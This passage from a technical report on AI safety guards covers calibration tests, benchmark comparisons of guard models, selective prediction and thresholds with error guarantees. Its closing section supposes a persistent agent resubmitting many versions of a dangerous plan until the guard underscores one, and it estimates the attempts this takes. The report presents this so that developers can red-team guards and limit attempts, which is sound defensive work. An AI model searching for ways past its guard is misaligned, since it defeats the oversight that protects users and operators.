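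Test cases must stay out of the replay buffer, so engineers can't measure coverage with known dangers they have added to it. If a sampler finds all 300 explanations in a held-out set, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of explanations of that kind. This bound applies only to dangers similar to those the engineers thought of.

Independent searches can find other missed explanations. Xu tested parallel tempering, which runs MCMC at several temperatures and lets the runs exchange states. On the many-well target, its estimate of the missing mass matched the true value almost exactly, but it took about 16 times as much computation as the mode search. Parallel tempering doesn't require curvature, so a developer could adapt it to causal graphs by adding, removing and reversing arrows. For text, the developer could search with a different language model or ask people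 who haven't read the sampler's output to look for explanations.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many explanations both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 explanations with rewards above some threshold, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is $40\times30/24=50$. The two lists contain 46 different explanations, so both searches missed about four. Searches that share a language model or a prompt tend to miss the same explanations, which makes this estimate too low.

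To decide when to stop searching, the developer repeats each search from different starting explanations and trains the sampler from several random seeds. If quadrupling the number of restarts still adds more than 10% to the number of explanations found or to their total reward, the search should continue. This rule is based on Xu's test for completeness, and the 10% threshold would first need checking on the enumerable problems.

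The last search should target explanations that make harm likely. It can use a second sampler that draws explanations in proportion to posterior times harm probability, the same shortcut that suits the largest-product rule. The guard uses this sampler only to find candidates, then scores each one by its ordinary prior times likelihood, so an alarming but implausible explanation gets little weight. In the folder example, adding D to the list with its reward of 5 raises the average harm probability from 0.016 to 0.060, and the guard blocks the command without retraining.

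## Check whether the probabilities are calibrated

Even a sampler that misses nothing gives wrong probabilities if the prior or the likelihoods are wrong. Calibration tests check for such errors by comparing the guard's scores with what happened afterwards.

### A test on held-out cases

The developer decides what counts as harm and collects cases with known outcomes. These cases must not have been used to train the guard or choose its threshold, and they must include actions the guard would block. Ordinary records contain no outcomes for blocked actions, so engineers have to run them in a sandbox.

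A reliability diagram sorts the cases into bins by score and plots the share that led to harm in each bin against the average score there. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. If $n_m$ of the $N$ cases fall into bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{harm rate}_m-\text{average score}_m\big|.$$

Most studies of guards compute ECE by comparing the guard's confidence in its own verdict with its accuracy, instead of using the harm probability. This groups scores of 0.04 and 0.96 together, because the first means 96% confidence in "safe" and the second means 96% confidence in "unsafe". Suppose harm follows 8% of the actions that score 0.04 and all of those that score 0.96. The "safe" verdicts are then right 92% of the time and the "unsafe" verdicts 100% of the time. If the two groups are the same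 size, average accuracy is 96% and the ECE is zero, even though the allowed actions lead to harm at twice the predicted rate. A developer with a threshold of 0.05 should therefore compute ECE from harm probabilities.

The usual ten bins of equal width are also too coarse, because a threshold of 0.05 falls in the middle of the lowest bin. Narrower bins need more cases, because in a bin with 100 cases and a harm rate of 0.05, even a perfectly calibrated guard will show an average gap of about 0.017 by chance.

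Proper scoring rules don't need bins. A rule is proper if a guard gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Log loss is also proper, and it penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If the true risk is 0.05 and a guard reports 0.0001, the expected Brier score rises only from 0.0475 to 0.0500, but the expected log loss rises from 0.20 to 0.46.

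The figure closest to the guard's purpose is the harm rate among the actions it allows at its actual threshold.

### Rare dangers and sample size

Suppose a guard gives each of 100,000 actions a score of 0.01, and 1,000 of them cause harm. Its ECE is zero. But 200 of the actions clean up folders that link to backups, and 180 of those destroy data. The other 99,800 actions cause the remaining 820 harms. The guard understates the risk of the folder cleanups by a factor of 90 and slightly overstates the risk of the other actions, and these errors cancel in the ECE.

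Checking the links separately would reveal the problem, since the scores predict two harms and 180 occur. But a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain only about two links, so developers have to build test cases for each danger they can name and check each kind separately. Calibration tests can't replace the search for missing explanations, because developers can't build tests for dangers they haven't thought of.

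Even a clean record supports only a limited claim. If the true harm rate among allowed actions is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

It therefore takes about 3,000 allowed cases with no harms to support a harm rate of at most 0.1%. One harm raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. A limit of one in a million would take three million cases with no harms.

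Blocked actions don't count towards the 3,000, so a guard that blocks half of all proposals needs 6,000 test cases. Runs on the same server aren't independent, because one wrong belief about that server affects them all. A guard also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true harm rate is exactly 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 allowed actions without a harm, compared with 74% if the rate is 0.01%.

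### The 2024 baseline

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' replies, at 11.4%. Calibration depended on which chatbot had written the reply. On replies to jailbreak attempts, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% for one chatbot to 37.3% for another.

On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, so it depends on the verdicts but not on the probabilities behind them. With an F1 this high, at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the error must be underconfidence. Underconfidence is usually the safer mistake for a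 guard with a low threshold, but ECE doesn't show the direction of an error.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the scores with temperature scaling, which doesn't require retraining the guards. The method needs labelled cases, and these are seldom available from a deployed guard's own traffic, so they fitted it on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest. The gains were small. WildGuard's average on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. On replies, a classifier from the HarmBench project improved from 17.8% to 14.6%, but MD-Judge got worse, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

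Contextual calibration needs no labelled cases. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and then divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gave that label for the empty input. On prompts, this lowered average ECE for five of six guards by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it made calibration worse for seven of nine guards.

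The correction can make calibration worse, as it did for WildGuard on one benchmark. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. This reduced the ECE to almost zero on two sets of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which also contains harmless texts.

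### Newer guards

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published a comparison of 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which restores hidden words under a "safe" and an "unsafe" assumption. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for some of these guards.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
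| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion weights) | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian (2 billion weights) | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. It is also higher than the 0.69 a guard would get by always predicting 0.5, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 made some extremely confident mistakes.

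These figures look better than those from 2024, but at least part of the apparent progress comes from using different benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 appears in both studies, and its average ECE was 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on replies in the earlier study but 9.5% in this one.

Measured calibration also depends on the definition of harm. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5% for the same guard on the same benchmark. Most of the difference is probably because Lek and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which counts texts with its third label, "controversial", as unsafe.

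Pham and colleagues are mainly concerned with familiar dangers in unfamiliar formats. The same Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and replies. They tested it and other guards on logs of AI agents (ATBench) and on two benchmarks where the guard must apply a written policy. Every public guard whose probabilities they could measure had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these three benchmarks.

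| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion weights) | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| AgentDoG, trained on agent logs | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard, trained on policies | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| UniGuard | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

UniGuard is Qwen3Guard after further training on 1,000 safety cases, each of which a language model rewrote in several formats, such as a conversation and an agent's log. One term in the training loss compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. This term penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Without it, the average expected calibration error was about 30%. Replacing it with temperature scaling gave an error of 18.5%, and the full method gave 7.9%. However, UniGuard had seen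 agent logs in training, so the result only covers new log formats and policies. Pham and colleagues don't claim that it extends to new kinds of danger.

*ToolSafe* reports that Qwen3Guard with 8 billion weights, a guard trained on chats, caught 85% of the unsafe calls in one set of agents' tool calls, where it did best among such guards. It caught 8% and 2% in two other sets. Based on the figures for the set where it caught 2%, about 29% of the calls it allowed were unsafe, almost exactly the share among all calls in that set.

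Some newer guards reason in text before they answer, which can make their scores much less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold hardly changes which cases it flags. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it caught about a tenth as many harmful ones as it did without that limit.

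Other changes to training have reduced calibration error less, or only on a narrower question. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to give the same score to paraphrases of a text. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one benchmark, but left it between 0.23 and 0.29. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard to predict the share of sampled continuations that turn out unsafe. Its average ECE was 72% lower than that of the best alternative. However, the same judge model supplied the targets for both training and testing, and the competing guards had not been trained to predict that share.

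As of late 2026, a guard can be fairly well calibrated on formats like those in its training data, but its average error there is still 6 to 9 percentage points, which is larger than a threshold of 0.05. The chat benchmarks record how people or models labeled a text, so they can't show whether a harm probability matches how often harm follows.

### Handing over doubtful cases

A guard can pass doubtful cases to a person or a slower model, which researchers call selective prediction. They measure coverage, which is the share of cases the guard decides itself, and the error rate on those cases. Pham and colleagues found that UniGuard could decide 73% to 78% of cases on the unfamiliar formats. A version without calibration could decide only 34% to 42%, but it was more accurate on the cases it decided. Most other recent evidence comes from question answering.

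Recalibration alone does little to improve selection. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that methods such as temperature scaling stretch or squeeze the scores but rarely change their order, so a system that hands over the most doubtful tenth of its cases will usually hand over the same ones. Better selection requires scores that rank the cases better, such as those from an ensemble. The paper also shows that a change in the data adds a separate error, which requires its own remedy.

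Entropy, a popular way to rank cases, can fail at strict error targets. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on general and medical questions. One of their measures was semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and calculates the spread over the groups. Many wrong answers had near-zero entropy because the model gave the same answer every time.

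This limits how low the error rate among accepted answers can go. If 40% of answers have zero entropy and 12% of those are wrong, even the strictest threshold accepts them all, so the error rate can't drop below 12%. On biomedical questions, no threshold on one model's entropy scores could bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. When the researchers set the threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

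Phillips and colleagues added a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. The classifier gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. Adding it usually brought error rates closer to their targets, except with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The classifier needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, which a guard model may lack for the rarest dangers.

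Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model keeps repeating its mistake. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using about 22,000 factual questions. After this training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of those questions, the trained models repeated the identical wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 78% of the time before the training, but only 51% of the time afterwards, which is about chance.

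Their counts also show that a fixed confidence threshold can admit more wrong answers after the training. Among the answers that one 8-billion-weight model gave with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6%. A guard that samples explanations from such a model may get the same wrong explanation repeatedly and wrongly treat the repetition as agreement.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

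Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to choose a threshold for any uncertainty score so that the error rate among accepted cases stays below a limit $\alpha$:

1. Fix $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each candidate, count the errors among the cases it accepts and compute an upper bound on its error rate at confidence $1-\delta/K$.
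3. Use the most permissive candidate whose bound is at most $\alpha$. If there is none, the limit is out of reach with this score and this much data.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold keeps the error rate among accepted cases within $\alpha$. For a single candidate threshold and no errors, the exact binomial bound (Clopper–Pearson) is the $3/n$ rule. If there are no errors, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted cases for one candidate and about 6,000 for 20. The simpler Hoeffding bound, which the paper also offers, would need about 1.5 million even for a single candidate.

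The algorithm printed in the paper takes its candidates from the calibration scores and doesn't divide $\delta$ by $K$. A developer who wants the proven guarantee should follow the steps above.

The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Other methods assume different things.

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The $3/n$ rule, and the threshold of Dong and Shinnou | Harm rate among allowed actions | Independent calibration cases from the same mix as deployment |
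| Conformal risk control, as in *CORA* | Average share of proposals that are both harmful and allowed | Calibration cases exchangeable with deployment |
| The Frequentist-Bayes protocol | How often the set of hypotheses leaves out the true one | Each hypothesis produces data in the same way, though the proportions may differ |
| The credible-set bound for an exact posterior | Risk under the true hypothesis | A positive prior for the truth, and no calibration cases |

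ECE and fitted temperatures also depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. If harmful cases are rarer in use than in the test, a guard calibrated on the test will overstate the risk. Shifting the log-odds by Bayes' rule corrects this if harmful and harmless cases otherwise look the same as in the test. There is no similar formula to correct for a new tool or a new kind of server.

### Agents that take many steps

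Calibrated harm probabilities for individual steps are not enough to determine the risk of a whole task. If each of 25 steps has a calibrated harm probability of 0.002 and the steps are independent, the total risk is about 5%. If the harms all depend on the same fact, so that either every step is harmful or none is, the total risk is only 0.2%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The researchers also measured calibration at several points during each run, and combining those points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long runs. A guard's developer should therefore report calibration separately for early and late steps.

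*OSGuard* reports a similar gap between accuracy on single actions and safety over whole tasks. Its best guard classified 79.9% of single actions correctly, but when it supervised an agent on 45 tasks with hidden hazards, the number of tasks completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

### Testing the epistemic part

A calibrated guard may still have a useless measure of epistemic uncertainty. If 2% of actions lead to harm, a guard that gives every action a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated. It can't distinguish a routine command from one it has never seen. (A network that always returns the prior can pass simulation-based calibration for the same reason.)

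Single outcomes can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty either. The timing bug and the doubtful folder both had a score of 0.05, and both scores can be calibrated. To tell them apart, engineers could copy 1,000 set-ups of each kind and run the command twice on each, restoring the data in between. Both runs would destroy data in two or three of the set-ups with the bug and in about 50 of those with the doubtful folder. A guard that mistakes one kind of uncertainty for the other will wrongly predict how many set-ups lose data in both runs.

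Developers can also check whether the uncertainty shrinks as they add data. If the guard estimates a harm rate near 0.05 from 100 relevant records, its hypotheses' estimates of that rate should have a standard deviation of about 0.022, falling to about 0.011 with 400 records. The large networks whose measured uncertainty collapsed when data were scarce would fail this check.

The developer can also leave a whole category out of training, such as every folder that contains a link, and test whether the hypotheses disagree more on that category than on familiar ones. The developer should repeat this test with several categories, because a method may recognize one kind of novelty and miss another. The result can even be reversed, as with the adapter ensemble that flagged its own training subject more often than unfamiliar ones.

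The most direct test is to look up the missing fact and see how much the guard's score changes. For the clean-up command, the four explanations give an average harm probability of 0.060 and a variance of 0.037. If the guard inspects many such folders and each inspection reveals which explanation is true, the root-mean-square change in its score should be about 0.19, the square root of that variance. Most scores will fall slightly and a few will jump to 0.90, but they should still average 0.060. If the scores move much more than predicted, the guard's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty was too low. This test needs cases where someone can find out the truth, so it suits questions about folders better than questions about users' intentions.

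### When the agent searches for mistakes

All these tests use actions that nobody chose for their low scores, but a persistent agent ends up with exactly such actions.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 versions of a dangerous plan, each with a true risk of 0.12. The guard's log-odds are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 3% of the versions score below 0.05. If the agent submits the lowest-scoring version, its score will typically be about 0.037. With 10,000 versions, the lowest score will be about 0.019, although the true risk is still 0.12. An agent that can't see the scores can submit one version after another, and will need about 34 attempts on average to get a score below 0.05.

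The actions that now score 0.037 are no longer a fair sample of those that used to, even though the guard hasn't changed and a test on ordinary data would give the same result as before. If the harm rate among allowed actions was 0.1% in testing, and a searching agent then supplies 1% of the allowed actions, all of them harmful, the rate rises to about 1.1%. Thresholds with finite-sample guarantees fail in the same way, because the agent's choices depend on the guard's errors, so the new cases no longer come from the same mix as the calibration data.

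Collecting more ordinary cases doesn't solve this. The developer has to let an agent or a red team search for ways past the guard and measure the harm rate among the actions that got through. Recalibrating on those actions helps only until the agent adapts to the new scores. Combining several models can reduce the problem but doesn't remove the errors they share, as the experiments with reward-model ensembles showed.

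Limiting the number of attempts is simpler. In the example, an agent with 100 attempts gets a version past the guard 95% of the time, while one limited to five succeeds 14% of the time. But the guard has to recognize the attempts as versions of the same plan, or the agent can start again with a new count.
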